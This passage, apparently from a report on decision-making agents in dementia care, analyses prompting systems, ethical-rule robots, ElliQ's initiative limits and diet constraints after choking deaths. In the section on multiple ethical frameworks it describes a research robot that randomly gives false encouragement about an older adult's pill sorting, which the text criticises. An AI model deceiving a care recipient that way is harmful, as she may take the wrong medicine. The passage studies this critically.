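The abstract reports that 78% of COACH's actions were correct, but in about three-quarters of those cases the correct action was to do nothing. Slightly more than half of COACH's prompts were unnecessary. Only 30 of the 147 correct prompts led the resident to complete the step.

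The system's most common mistake was telling people to use soap, and 59 of these prompts came after they had finished. The developers had designed the system's estimate to drift slowly from "hands clean" back to "hands not washed", so that it would still prompt someone it had wrongly classified as done. When a resident took a long time to dry her hands, this drift triggered a false prompt to start again.

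After an unnecessary prompt, some residents became irritated or confused and were then less likely to finish, even if the next prompt was correct. One woman told the system to shut up. After a missed prompt, residents usually could not finish alone, but they were less frustrated, and COACH often called the care worker. A false alarm during handwashing could therefore be worse for the resident than a missed need. For Mrs Ellis, a missed need is probably worse, because unnoticed pain lasts longer and nobody is waiting in the corridor. An agent that handles both situations needs a separate set of losses for each.

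#### Later systems

*POMDP Models for Assistive Technology*, by Hoey, Poupart and colleagues, proposed a general version of the model for various tasks that matter to older people. The group included developers of COACH. *The tool in the brain*, a 2014 review, describes two similar projects, TEBRA for brushing teeth and CogWatch for tasks such as making tea. Evidence from trials grew more slowly. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review from 2016, found only two studies of prompting systems for handwashing, one with eight participants and the other, the COACH trial, with six.

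*Intelligent Home Care Environment for Dementia Care*, by Chang, Kramer and colleagues, describes a recent Dutch prototype that reminds people with early dementia to eat. It gives up to three reminders per meal, starting with a mild one such as music and ending with a voice or video. The software learns which combination of reminders works for a person at each mealtime. This method is simpler than a POMDP because it does not estimate a hidden need or plan ahead. The person can press "yes" to confirm they have eaten or "stop" to end the reminders.

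The software's choices settled after about 50 simulated meals, or 17 days. Six care experts saw a demonstration and liked the idea, but warned that changing the signals too often could confuse people. Nobody with dementia had used the software, so the results do not show whether a real person would eat or remember what the "stop" button does.

### Asking the resident

If Mrs Ellis can answer, the agent can ask her what she needs, but her answer is also an observation with an error rate. Suppose she would say yes to "Are you bored?" 90% of the time if she was bored and 10% of the time if she wasn't (illustrative numbers). A yes then raises the probability of boredom to 76%. That is just enough to make music the better choice, because the remaining possibilities include hunger, for which music is a less serious mistake. Averaged over both answers, asking reduces the expected loss from 2 to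 1.91, before counting any loss from the delay.

Now suppose she tends to agree with whatever people suggest, and says yes half the time even when she isn't bored. A yes then raises the probability that she is bored to only 39%, and the agent should send a care worker whether she says yes or no. If the agent still assumes that she rarely says yes by mistake, it will start music after every yes, and its expected loss will be 3.5, so she would have been better off if it had not asked.

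#### How reliable the answers are

Agreement of this kind is a known problem in care homes. I Advance Senior Care's *Measuring resident satisfaction more accurately* reports studies by the Borun Center, an ageing research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles. In these studies, nursing-home residents tended to answer direct questions about satisfaction favourably, even when their care had known problems.

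People with dementia can still give some useful answers. Döbler and Drasch (2026) compared residents' answers to closed and open questions on the same topics in Bavarian nursing homes. The answers were generally consistent, but less so as cognitive ability declined. Consistency is only a partial check on accuracy, because a resident who always says she is fine will be consistent even when she is not fine.

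Overall figures about mood can be misleading. In *Concordance of self- and informant-rated depressive symptoms in nursing home residents*, 37% of residents with dementia had relevant depressive symptoms by their own ratings, and 39% did by the ratings of people who knew them, but there was minimal agreement about which residents had the symptoms. The study can't show whose ratings were right, since other people may not notice a resident's low mood, or the resident may find it hard to describe.

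Some residents may also have reasons to hide a problem. *A cross-sectional study to compare care needs of individuals* found that only half of the people with a dementia diagnosis in Dutch residential homes reported needing help with memory. The researchers suggest that some gave the answer they thought others would approve of. Carers interviewed for *A qualitative exploration of the content and face validity of preference-based measures* said that a person with dementia might fully understand a question but answer it to influence the person asking. One carer attributed this to the person's fear of being moved out of their home.

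These studies asked about care, mood or memory over a longer period. Answers to "Do you need the toilet?" may be more reliable because they depend less on memory, but that needs a separate test. The test would have to compare the answers with something other than the agent's guess, such as what happened when a care worker took the resident to the bathroom.

#### How to ask

Concrete questions seem to work better than general ones. HealthDay's *Questions Key to Rating Nursing Home Care* describes a study in which researchers knew that a service had improved. Residents' answers reflected the improvement when they were asked how many times staff had helped them walk that day, but not when they were asked whether they were satisfied with how often staff helped them walk. An agent could likewise ask "Does your hip hurt?" instead of "Is everything all right?"

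The agent should also word its questions so that agreement is the safe answer. If Mrs Ellis says yes merely to be agreeable, "Does anything hurt?" leads to an unnecessary visit from a care worker, while "Are you comfortable?" may leave her pain unnoticed. The agent could ask both, and a yes to each would suggest that neither answer is reliable. This would not help with a resident who refuses everything. One woman in the COACH trial often answered the prompt to use soap with a polite "No thank you", though she would use it when a person asked.

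Another participant, by contrast, followed 34% of COACH's prompts, the highest rate in the group, whether they were right or wrong. When he followed a wrong one, he went back to a step he had already done, became confused and needed more help from the care worker. An agent that treated his cooperation as evidence that its prompts were right would become more confident in its mistakes.

The agent could estimate separately how reliably each resident answers. In *The identification of residents capable of accurately describing daily care*, Simmons and Schnelle (2001) studied 177 incontinent residents of four nursing homes to find a way to identify those who could give accurate information. A diagnosis alone would be a poor guide, and a single test might be too, because a resident who answers well in the morning may be too tired to do so by late afternoon.

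Frequent questions can also tire residents, so the agent should ask sparingly. The reaction to COACH's unnecessary prompts suggests that a pointless question can make the next one less useful. If Mrs Ellis doesn't answer, the agent should record that it has no answer, because treating silence as a no would lead it to overlook the needs of residents who find it hardest to speak.

### When people want an agent to step in

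The harm an intervention does also depends on whether the person welcomes it. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, showed storyboards of imagined agents to 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each an older person with memory problems and a relative or other informal carer. All took part in the United States, most through senior centres in low-income areas. In one storyboard, a man who has wandered off before walks towards his front door while his wife is out. The agent locks the door and messages her.

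The healthy participants mostly wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Several resisted having one, and some feared that accepting help would bring on the very decline it was meant to ease. People with memory problems were more willing to let the agent take the initiative. They imagined it speaking up for them once they could no longer speak for themselves, and one woman wanted to name it in her legal papers while she was still able to decide.

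The carers generally wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. They also wanted to know about danger but dreaded constant alerts. Their wish for control can conflict with the older person's wish for an advocate, particularly if the agent has to argue against the carer. People with memory problems also had reservations, and one worried that the bot would "rat you out" to her children about her driving.

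For an agent that minimises expected loss, the same action can carry a different loss for different people. An uninvited suggestion might annoy a healthy person who values doing things herself, while someone with memory problems might mind it less than having the agent notice a mistake and do nothing. A single table of losses for the whole home would not reflect these differences, and a table made when a resident moved in could become wrong as her memory declined.

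The study is better evidence of what people worry about than of what they would accept. Nobody used a real agent, and the groups are hard to compare because the healthy participants saw stories about healthy characters, while the pairs saw stories about people with memory problems. Participants also chose their own group, and seven of the 16 in the healthy group reported memory problems on a questionnaire. Everyone with memory problems lived at home and was well enough to consent, and the researchers interviewed no professional carers. Mrs Ellis might agree with the people who wanted an advocate, but their answers cannot establish that she would want an agent to act for her now.

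## Choosing an intervention

The loss table for Mrs Ellis gave each outcome a single number. Playing music while she was in pain had a loss of 10, but the table did not separate the loss due to her pain from the loss due to disregarding what she wanted. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, keep such considerations separate. Their eldercare robot scores each possible action on several duties, then ranks the actions using a rule that software derives from ethicists' judgements.

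### Seven duties and six actions

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give the robot ten perceptions. Two concern its battery (low or fully charged), and three concern medication: a reminder is due, the robot has given it, or the patient has refused the dose. The other five are persistent immobility, engagement, a lack of interaction, a warning given and a warning ignored. From these perceptions, the software works out how far each of six actions would satisfy a duty (a positive score) or violate it (a negative score). When a medication reminder falls due, the scores are:

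| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour commitments | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Maintain readiness | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Minimise harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do good | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Minimise non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Prevent immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

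The robot chooses "remind", the only action that honours its commitments. Adding up the columns would instead have produced a tie at −1 between "charge", "remind" and "seek task". "Remind" beats "charge" only if two degrees of commitment outweigh two degrees of readiness, and it beats "seek task" only if they also outweigh two degrees of good to the patient. The ranking rule therefore adds an ethical judgement to the scores.

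The robot issues the reminder because it has committed to doing so. The medicine's benefit does not affect this choice, since "remind" and charging both score −1 for doing good. Harm, non-interaction and immobility score zero for every action, so they cannot affect the current ranking. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz explain in *Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that the software recalculates the scores and sorts the actions again when the perceptions change.

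### A rule for notifying an overseer

If the patient refuses the medicine, the robot has to decide whether to tell an overseer, such as a nurse. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, work through a case in which notifying is the right choice. Notifying satisfies the duty to prevent harm by one degree and violates autonomy by one, which they write as (1, −1). Keeping quiet scores (−1, 1). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the difference between the two actions:

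(1 − (−1), −1 − 1) = (2, −2)

Notifying is two degrees better at preventing harm and two degrees worse for autonomy.

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program of the same name that turns such cases into a rule. The program starts with a rule so broad that it ranks all actions equally. For each case it also creates the reverse, here (−2, 2), which the finished rule must reject. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the rule rejects every reversed case. If this also excludes a genuine case, the program adds an alternative clause to cover it. If the ethicists have judged two cases with identical scores differently, they have to name a feature that distinguishes the cases or score an existing one on a finer scale.

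For medication, the program produced a rule with three clauses. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

1. It is at least one degree better at preventing harm.
2. It is at least three degrees better at benefiting the patient.
3. It is at most one degree worse on harm, three on benefit and one on autonomy.

The refused dose satisfies clause 1, because 2 is more than 1, so the robot notifies the overseer. The loss of autonomy makes no difference, since that clause does not mention it. Clause 3 protects refusals when less is at stake, which becomes clear when the rule compares the actions in the opposite order. The first row below is the published case, with benefit taken as zero, and the other two are illustrative:

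| What notifying changes | Harm prevented | Benefit | Autonomy | Is notifying preferable? | Is keeping quiet preferable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents serious harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Yes, by clause 1 | No |
| Makes the patient more comfortable | 0 | +2 | −2 | No | Yes, by clause 3 |
| Prevents moderate harm | +1 | 0 | −2 | Yes, by clause 1 | Yes, by clause 3 |

In the last row, the rule ranks each action above the other. The robot is designed to treat such actions as equally good and may take either, so the way its software breaks ties could determine whether a nurse hears about a moderately harmful refusal. A home should test a learned rule on borderline cases like this one, because a rule that fits all its training cases can still fail to give a clear answer here.

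Anderson and Anderson also imagine a robot called ETHEL working in an assisted living facility. A resident in the middle of a conversation tells ETHEL he will take his medicine later, and the robot accepts this. By the second reminder, a doctor has said the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. The resident ignores the robot, which explains the problem to him and then informs a nurse. His response hardly changes between the two reminders, but the expected harm does, based on what the doctor said.

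### What the robot takes as fact

The ranking can only be as good as the perceptions behind it, and the software treats "persistent immobility" as a fact, with no probability attached. If Mrs Ellis leaves her radio tag on a table for two hours, the software could conclude that she has not moved and choose an action to get her moving. It would give this perception the same weight as a nurse's report that she had sat in one place all afternoon.

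Adding probabilities to the rule would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the robot infers that Mrs Ellis has refused a dose, but there is a 40% chance (an illustrative figure) that she took it out of the sensor's view. If she took it, notifying prevents no harm, so the average difference in harm is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, which still satisfies clause 1. If the chance that she took it were 55%, the average would be 0.9 and the robot would not send a notification. The cutoff is 50% for every medicine with a harm difference of 2, but a home would want a nurse to check on a possibly missed dose of insulin even if the probability that it was missed were much lower. Expected loss can treat insulin differently because it has no fixed upper limit on harm.

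The ten perceptions also leave out much of what an eldercare agent needs to respond to. None of them covers hunger, pain, a full bladder or a resident who keeps standing up. If Mrs Ellis's restlessness were the only thing happening, the robot's scores would not change, and it would carry on charging or looking for a task.

### Agreement among ethicists

The method assumes that ethicists agree on enough cases to train the rule. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) expect this agreement because they think people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. Anderson and Anderson think it would be unwise to let such a system operate where there is no consensus.

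Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued in 2018 that the field's assumptions make it inevitable that machines will take over moral roles now reserved for people. The Andersons replied in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that people should stay involved in decisions where the ethics is not agreed, and that the people who design and build a machine should be responsible for its unethical behaviour. Some of their co-authors were more cautious. Adam Poulsen would allow care robots to make ethical decisions only in predetermined situations, and Alan Winfield doubted that it was wise to use explicitly ethical machines in the real world at all.

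The Andersons' reply sets a sensible limit, but someone has to notice the disagreement before the robot acts. Anderson and Anderson say that GenEth can help because it shows whether ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much weight it deserves. That is an advantage over a single loss figure, but GenEth does not help with disagreement about the facts. Ethicists may all agree that a case scored (2, −2) justifies calling a nurse, while Mrs Ellis's daughter and her care worker disagree about whether Mrs Ellis refused the tablet or forgot what it was.

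The Andersons' proposed "Ethical Turing Test" has the same gap. It gives a machine and an ethicist the same dilemma and counts how often their answers match. The facts of the dilemma are already settled, so a robot could pass and still act badly because it misperceived the situation.

### Preference rules

Another approach is to apply the considerations in a fixed order, so that some of them cannot be traded away. Han and Pereira, in *Intention-based Decision Making via Intention Recognition and its Applications*, continue their example of the man looking for something in his living room. Once the system has decided that he wants a drink, it chooses between coffee, tea, juice and water as follows:

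1. Exclude what is unsuitable. High blood pressure, trouble sleeping or a late hour rules out coffee, and a late hour also rules out juice.
2. Apply preferences for the time and temperature. The program favours coffee in the morning, juice above 32°C and tea below 10°C.
3. Look ahead to scheduled events. If the man has a health check the next day, it avoids drinks high in sugar or caffeine, which could distort the result.
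4. Choose the most enjoyable remaining option. Coffee has a pleasure level of 3, tea 2, juice 1 and water 0.

The published results show how the suggestion changes:

| Circumstances | Suggestion |
|---|---|
| 6 pm, 16°C, no health problems | Coffee, with or without water |
| The same, with high blood pressure | Tea |
| The same, with no health problems but a check the next day | Tea or water |
| 6 pm, 8°C, no health problems | Tea |
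| 6 pm, 35°C, no health problems | Juice, with or without water |
| Midnight, 16°C, no health problems | Tea |

The program never suggests a drink it has excluded on health grounds, however much the person would enjoy it. A system that adds up scores could suggest that drink if its score for pleasure were large enough to outweigh the risk. Applying the rules in a fixed order also makes the suggestion easy to explain, because the program can list the rules that removed each alternative.

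The exclusions depend on a complete record. Han and Pereira use a form of logic in which a statement counts as false unless the program can establish it. If nobody has entered a man's high blood pressure, the program treats him as not having it and may suggest coffee. A safer version for a care home would distinguish "no high blood pressure" from "not recorded" and prompt a nurse to check the second. Mrs Ellis could be in danger even if her record were complete, because none of the published rules covers the texture of a drink.

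The program can also start from the wrong intention. By default, it acts on whichever intention is most likely at that moment, however narrow the lead. Han and Pereira provide another command that reports the probability, so a designer could set a threshold, such as 80%, below which the program suggests nothing. With that threshold, it would make no suggestion in Mrs Ellis's case, where three needs are tied at 26%.

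### Drawing on several ethical theories

Both methods so far require designers to choose one set of ethical priorities. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues doubt that a single ethical framework can suit every interaction between people and robots. Their design stores separate sets of cases for five ethical theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics. A sixth set represents the opinions of ordinary people.

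In the example, an older adult practises sorting pills while a robot gives feedback. The robot must decide whether to be honest about the results or give false encouragement so that the person keeps practising. To create the cases, the researchers collected 100 survey responses from the public and 22 valid responses from ethics experts. Each case records whether the person's performance was acceptable or poor and whether they were calm or frustrated, which makes four possible situations.

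Someone chooses a theory in advance, and the robot finds the stored case closest to the current situation. It then selects honesty or deception at random, using probabilities from the survey. If, for example, 60% of the answers favoured encouragement and 40% honesty, it would deceive the person six times out of ten. Because the experts disagreed, the robot would treat the same resident inconsistently, and might tell her the truth about a mistake on Monday and praise her for the same mistake on Tuesday. For pill sorting, this is also a safety problem, since someone who believes that she sorts her pills correctly may take the wrong ones.

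The design can be used to compare the theories, but not to determine which one a care home should use. Chen and colleagues present it mainly as a research tool and describe experiments with people as a planned next step.

### Robots that can bend a rule

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) returns to the case of a resident who refuses a dose of medicine. The simulated robot must obey the resident's instructions, and it must alert a care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder but does not take the medicine. It can break a rule if an experienced eldercare practitioner's opinions on similar cases support doing so and the result fits the robot's "character", a group of settings for autonomy, wellbeing and risk.

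The researchers compared four characters in six versions of the dilemma, with a resident who kept acknowledging reminders and never took the medicine. In three versions, missing a dose could be fatal, or the resident had already missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance. There, all four robots alerted the care worker at the first failure. They differed most when the medicine was of low importance:

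| Character | No earlier doses missed | Two earlier doses missed |
|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Reminds again, then records the missed dose | Reminds again, then records it |
| Moderate on all three | Reminds again, then records it | Keeps reminding |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Reminds again, then alerts | Alerts at the first failure |

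The first robot rated it too risky to only record the missed dose, so it nagged the resident indefinitely. Avoiding risk did not make it cautious in the ordinary sense. The settings constrain each action separately, and together they can produce behaviour nobody would have asked for.

Two ethicists rated the robots from 1 to 5, taking into account each robot's character and rules and the practitioner's opinion. Most ratings were 3 or higher. The lowest, a 2, was for the moderate robot's endless reminders. The ethicists gave the same rating in 12 of the 24 cases, differed by one point in 10, and differed by two points in 2. With only two raters, this is slight evidence that ethicists will not always agree, even about a simplified dilemma with every fact supplied.

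The classification of medicines deserves more attention than the ratings. The example given of a low-importance medicine is a painkiller. If Mrs Ellis missed hers, a robot tuned for autonomy might only record it, and an offsite care worker would see the record at one of several weekly reviews. ETHEL called a nurse about a missed dose because missing it would leave the resident in pain. The responses differ because of how someone classified the medicine before the robot was switched on.

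The software also treats a missed dose as the resident's choice, so recording the missed dose gets a positive score for autonomy. But a resident with dementia may say "yes" to the reminder and forget it before she reaches the tablet. In that case she didn't decide to skip the dose, and the positive score is unjustified.

Ramanayake and Nallur deliberately simplified the simulation and do not intend it for real use. They suggest that each facility could adjust its robots' characters to local values. But a short-staffed home could then choose the character that calls for help least often and describe the choice as support for independence.

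### Music, activities, conversation and companion robots

Ethical rules are less useful for choosing between a song and a walk. If Mrs Ellis is bored, both may score the same on every duty, so the choice depends on which one will relieve her boredom.

The loss table in the previous section was based on the assumption that music always relieves boredom. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the woman is bored, with the rest split between pain and needing the toilet. Music then has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, slightly better than the 2.0 for sending a care worker. If music relieves boredom only half the time, and leaving her bored has a loss of 2, its expected loss rises by 0.8 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.8, to 2.6, so sending a care worker is better. At 80% certainty, music would have to work nearly nine times out of ten to be worth trying first. At 90% certainty, about four times in ten would be enough.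 These numbers are illustrative, but they show that an agent needs to know how often an intervention works as well as how likely the need is.

Trials usually report a standardised effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The effect on agitation was −0.91 in the trial of Cohen-Mansfield's procedure and −0.49 in the team's previous trial. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen resident from the treated group would be less agitated than one from the control group about 74% of the time in the later trial and 64% in the earlier one. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

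Neither percentage is the chance that music will help Mrs Ellis. The later trial matched a mix of interventions to each resident, so its result applies to the whole programme. We can't assume that an agent playing the same playlist to everyone would have the same effect. Ranking the options would require a trial that compares them with one another, preferably in the same residents.

Until a home has such results, practical differences can guide the choice. An agent can start and stop music at any hour without help. Folding towels or going outdoors usually requires a member of staff to set up the activity or come along. A conversation with a care worker takes the most staff time, but the worker may notice that Mrs Ellis winces when she shifts in her chair. That is a strong reason to prefer conversation when the agent is unsure whether she is bored or in pain, even if music would entertain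 her equally well.

Companion robots vary too much to count as one intervention. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Hastings Center for Bioethics, distinguishes talking robots from PARO and Joy for All, which resemble soft toy seals, puppies or cats. Developers designed the animal-like robots to reduce anxiety in older adults with dementia, often in shared care settings. These robots give no advice, so they cannot direct a resident to food that is unsafe for her, but they can still keep her quiet when she is in pain.

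There is little evidence on the long-term effects of the newer AI companions. According to Berlinger and colleagues, no long-term datasets yet exist on older adults' use of AI tools. They cite Walter Boot, a researcher on ageing, who says nobody yet knows which kinds of AI, if any, lead to lasting health benefits.

### What ElliQ may start on its own

ElliQ is one of the few companions in use that decide when to speak. Intuition Robotics built it for socially isolated people who live alone. It has no face, looks like a desk lamp, stands beside a touch screen and talks using a large language model. New York State piloted it in 2022. Washington State piloted it in 2024 and began paying for it in 2026 through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

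Berlinger and colleagues analyse the company's code of ethics and related documents, which set out how much initiative the robot may take:

| ElliQ may do this unprompted | ElliQ needs the user's agreement | ElliQ must not do this |
|---|---|---|
| Start a conversation when it detects the user | Promote a goal that a caregiver has suggested | Access or manage financial data, even if the user asks |
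| Recommend healthy behaviour | Share the user's data | Pretend to be human |
| Suggest calling a relative or friend, and offer to set up the call | Carry out health screenings for professionals | Use the relationship to sell more products |
| Keep track of medication | | Discuss medical details in front of a guest |
| Notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell | | Make unlimited attempts to start a conversation |

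Notifying a caregiver shares information about the user, so it presumably relies on permission given in advance. Health professionals have more power than family caregivers because, if the user connects ElliQ to them, they can set some goals themselves, such as instructions for taking medicine.

The daily limit on starting conversations is meant to prevent users from depending too heavily on the robot, and it goes against the usual commercial incentive to maximise use. It would also be a good rule for a care home, but an agent that also asked residents about pain should not count those questions towards the limit. Otherwise, it could reach the limit in the morning and be unable to ask Mrs Ellis about pain in the afternoon.

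Most of the other safeguards assume that the user can understand and refuse a suggestion. The code says that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations, and that their wishes should govern this behaviour "when possible". A person living alone with a clear mind can tell the robot to stop suggesting a walk, but Mrs Ellis might agree to be polite, or set off and forget where she was going. ElliQ also reminds users that it is a robot, especially if they seem confused, but she may forget the reminder within minutes. The company did not design ElliQ for someone in her position, and a home that bought it for residents with dementia would have to add the missing safeguards itself.

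The documents describe what the company wants ElliQ to do, but the preprint does not measure how often the robot does it. Two of the preprint's seven authors work for Intuition Robotics, one as chief executive, and both helped write the documents it analyzes. Independent researchers could check directly whether ElliQ follows some of the rules, for example by counting the conversations it starts in a day and recording how it responds after a user says no.

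## Limits the agent must keep to

ElliQ may not manage its user's money, even if she asks it to. A rule like this is a constraint, which means the agent excludes the action before it compares the scores of its options. If the rule were only a preference, a large enough benefit elsewhere could outweigh it.

Suppose Mrs Ellis looks towards the tea trolley, and the probability that she is hungry rises to 90%. A biscuit has a loss of 0 if she is hungry and 10 if she isn't, so its expected loss is 1.0. Her swallowing disorder adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of fatal choking, with a loss of 1,000, which brings the total to 1.5. Sending a care worker has a loss of 2.0, so the agent offers the biscuit. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

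The home could raise the loss for a death to 10,000. The biscuit's expected loss would then be 6.0, and the agent would send a care worker. But if someone later changed the estimated chance of fatal choking to 1 in 20,000, the agent would choose the biscuit again, and nobody has measured that chance for Mrs Ellis. A constraint against food of the wrong texture doesn't depend on the loss assigned to a death or the estimated chance of choking.

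### Choosing among the permitted actions

An agent can combine constraints with expected loss as follows:

choose the action with the lowest expected loss, among those for which P(action breaks constraint c | what the agent knows) ≤ the limit for c, for every constraint c

The formula uses a probability because the agent is never completely sure who is in the chair or what is on the plate. A limit of zero would rule out almost every action, including offering a glass of water. Assigning an infinite loss to breaking a constraint would not help either, because every action with any chance of breaking one would have an infinite expected loss, and the agent could not rank those actions.

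The probability of breaking the constraint has to include uncertainty about the facts. Suppose the chair sensor indicates a 95% chance that the person is Mrs Ellis's neighbour, who can eat anything, and a 5% chance that it is Mrs Ellis. An agent that assumes the person is the neighbour, because that is more likely, will calculate that a biscuit cannot break the constraint. The correct probability is 5%, which is 50 times a limit of 1 in 1,000.

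Even that limit can allow many breaches over a year. If an agent offers each of 40 residents three snacks a day, and each offer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the diet rule, the home can expect about 44 breaches a year. Most would not make anyone choke, but it would be safer to decide how many breaches a year are tolerable and calculate the limit for each action from that.

Sometimes no action satisfies every constraint, so the agent needs a fallback that is always allowed, such as a silent message to a care worker's phone.

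### Swallowing disorders and choking

Difficulty swallowing (dysphagia) is common in care homes. Dell’Aquila, Jukic Peladic and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and management of dysphagia in nursing home residents*, found it in 30.3% of 3,451 residents in seven European countries and Israel. Their counts imply that it affected 7% of residents with little or no cognitive impairment but 59% of those with the most severe impairment. The residents least able to explain that they can't eat something are therefore the most likely to have dysphagia.

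Within a year, 31.3% of the residents with dysphagia had died, compared with 17.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, disability and several illnesses, residents with dysphagia still had a 58% higher risk of death, though this does not show that dysphagia caused the extra deaths.

The data date from 2009 to 2011, and staff identified dysphagia by observation, without instruments. For other methods, *Prevalence and risk factors of dysphagia among nursing home residents* cites rates of 13.4% where staff answered a yes-or-no question and 52.7% in a South Korean study that used a screening test. The populations also differed, but an agent that relies on staff's answers may miss many cases.

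Homes usually respond to swallowing problems by changing the texture of food and thickening drinks. In the studies covered by *Interventions to prevent aspiration in older adults with dysphagia*, this mostly reduced the risk of aspiration (food or liquid entering the airway). One study found no clear link between the thickness of liquids and the prevention of pneumonia. A texture rule is therefore a sensible precaution, but it does not make a meal safe.

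Choking causes or contributes to about 400 deaths a year among people of all ages in England and Wales, according to *Evaluation of DeChoker, an Airway Clearance Device (ACD)*. Soft foods are often the cause among older people, so an agent should not assume that soft food is safe. In the Australian state of Victoria, choking-related deaths rose from 17 in 2023 to 38 in 2024, according to the trade publication HelloCare (2026). An official alert there listed serving residents food that did not match their care plans as a common failure.

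Some of these deaths may go unrecognised. *Inquests into the deaths of Dimosthenis Gesios & Maureen McGreevy* (Lee, 2026), a coroner's findings from New South Wales, describes two deaths at the same Sydney care home. Nobody had told Mr Gesios's doctor about possible choking, so the doctor certified that Mr Gesios had died from a seizure while being fed. A post-mortem examination found bread and scrambled egg blocking his airway.

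### How a diet rule can fail

#### The care plan is out of date

If a speech therapist restricts Mrs Ellis's diet in the morning and nobody updates her care plan, the agent may offer her something unsafe in the afternoon without breaking any rule it has on record.

A blank entry is also risky. Suppose a home's records identify 90% of residents with dysphagia (an illustrative figure), and that 30.3% of residents have it. Among residents with no swallowing problem on record, the share who actually have one is:

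0.303 × 0.10 / (0.303 × 0.10 + 0.697) ≈ 4.2%

This figure would fall below 1 in 1,000 only if the records missed no more than about one case in 430. That seems unrealistic, since *Oropharyngeal dysphagia and associated factors among individuals living in nursing homes* reports that homes often lack procedures for routine screening. Some snacks are safe for some people with swallowing problems, but an agent should not treat a blank entry as permission to give one.

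Records can also contradict each other. Ms McGreevy was on a "minced and moist" diet. Yet a nutrition profile dated ten days before she died listed white bread among the foods she liked, and an assessment from the previous month included an instruction to help her spread jam on bread. An agent could conclude from these entries that she liked bread and usually ate it.

Homola and Patkos (2014), in *Different Types of Conflicting Knowledge in AmI Environments*, note that designers often treat background knowledge as complete and unchanging, and that a person will probably have to resolve conflicts within it. When two entries about a resident's diet conflict, the agent should apply the stricter one and ask a nurse to correct the record.

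#### The resident or the food is the wrong one

Besides mistaking Mrs Ellis for her neighbour, the agent can know who she is but be wrong about the food in front of her.

On the day Ms McGreevy died, the kitchen prepared mince, rice and capsicum for her, which suited her diet. According to a kitchen worker, each tray carried a card listing the resident's diet. But a care worker brought her a different tray, with pumpkin soup, coffee and half a slice of buttered bread. Lee could not establish why. A check in the kitchen would have missed the mistake because the meal prepared for her was correct, so the agent needs to check both the person and the plate when the meal is served.

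The danger can also outlast the meal. The care worker collected the tray at about 5:45 pm, and Ms McGreevy was found choking at about 7 pm. The coroner concluded she had probably eaten the bread shortly before then. A nurse consultant had described her habit of hoarding bread, so an empty tray was weak evidence that she had finished eating.

#### The rule covers food but not drink

Suppose the agent must not offer Mrs Ellis food of the wrong texture. It rules out a biscuit and offers tea instead, although a thin liquid can also enter her airway. The agent has followed the rule, but the rule is too narrow because it doesn't cover drinks.

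A rule for drinks is not always enough either. Coronial's *Finding into death of Saba Pietropaolo* (2026), a machine-written summary of another coroner's case, concerns a 90-year-old woman whose speech pathologist had recommended thick fluids only. She died after drinking thin coffee that her family had requested. The home required a signed consent form for such exceptions, but the form was completed only after the fatal incident. Software could help by withholding the drink until an authorised person had completed the form and a nurse had confirmed the decision.

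Diet categories can be unclear. International guidance allowed "gelled bread" in a minced and moist diet, but Lee found that staff generally misunderstood what it was. Mr Gesios, who was on this diet, choked after a care worker fed him scrambled eggs and bread dipped in a chocolate drink. The coroner asked the organisation behind the guidance to consider removing gelled bread or defining it better. If a developer had turned the staff's understanding into a rule such as "moist bread is allowed", the agent would have repeated their mistake.

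Under a safer rule, the agent may give a resident something to swallow only if a clinician has cleared it for her. Some risk would remain with approved food. McGregor (2025), in *Finding into Death Without Inquest*, reports that an 89-year-old woman choked on food in her dinner meal plan. The agent should therefore give Mrs Ellis even approved food only when someone who can help her is nearby.

### Other common limits

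A care home would need constraints in several other areas, some of which come from the law:

| Area | Example of an action to block | What the agent needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Giving a second dose | What the resident has already taken |
| Physical restraint | Blocking her way out of a chair | Whether the action would stop her moving |
| No-go rooms | Entering an occupied bathroom | Where the robot is and who is inside |
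| Quiet hours | Playing music at 2 am | Who is asleep nearby |
| Spending | Ordering slippers with her money | Whether the action commits her to paying |
| Disclosure | Telling a visitor about her incontinence | Who is listening and what they may know |

A spending rule is fairly easy to enforce because the home can deny the agent access to payments. A rule against restraint is harder to enforce because whether an action restrains someone depends on its effect. For example, a robot that parks in front of Mrs Ellis's chair can keep her there even if it was never commanded to restrain her.

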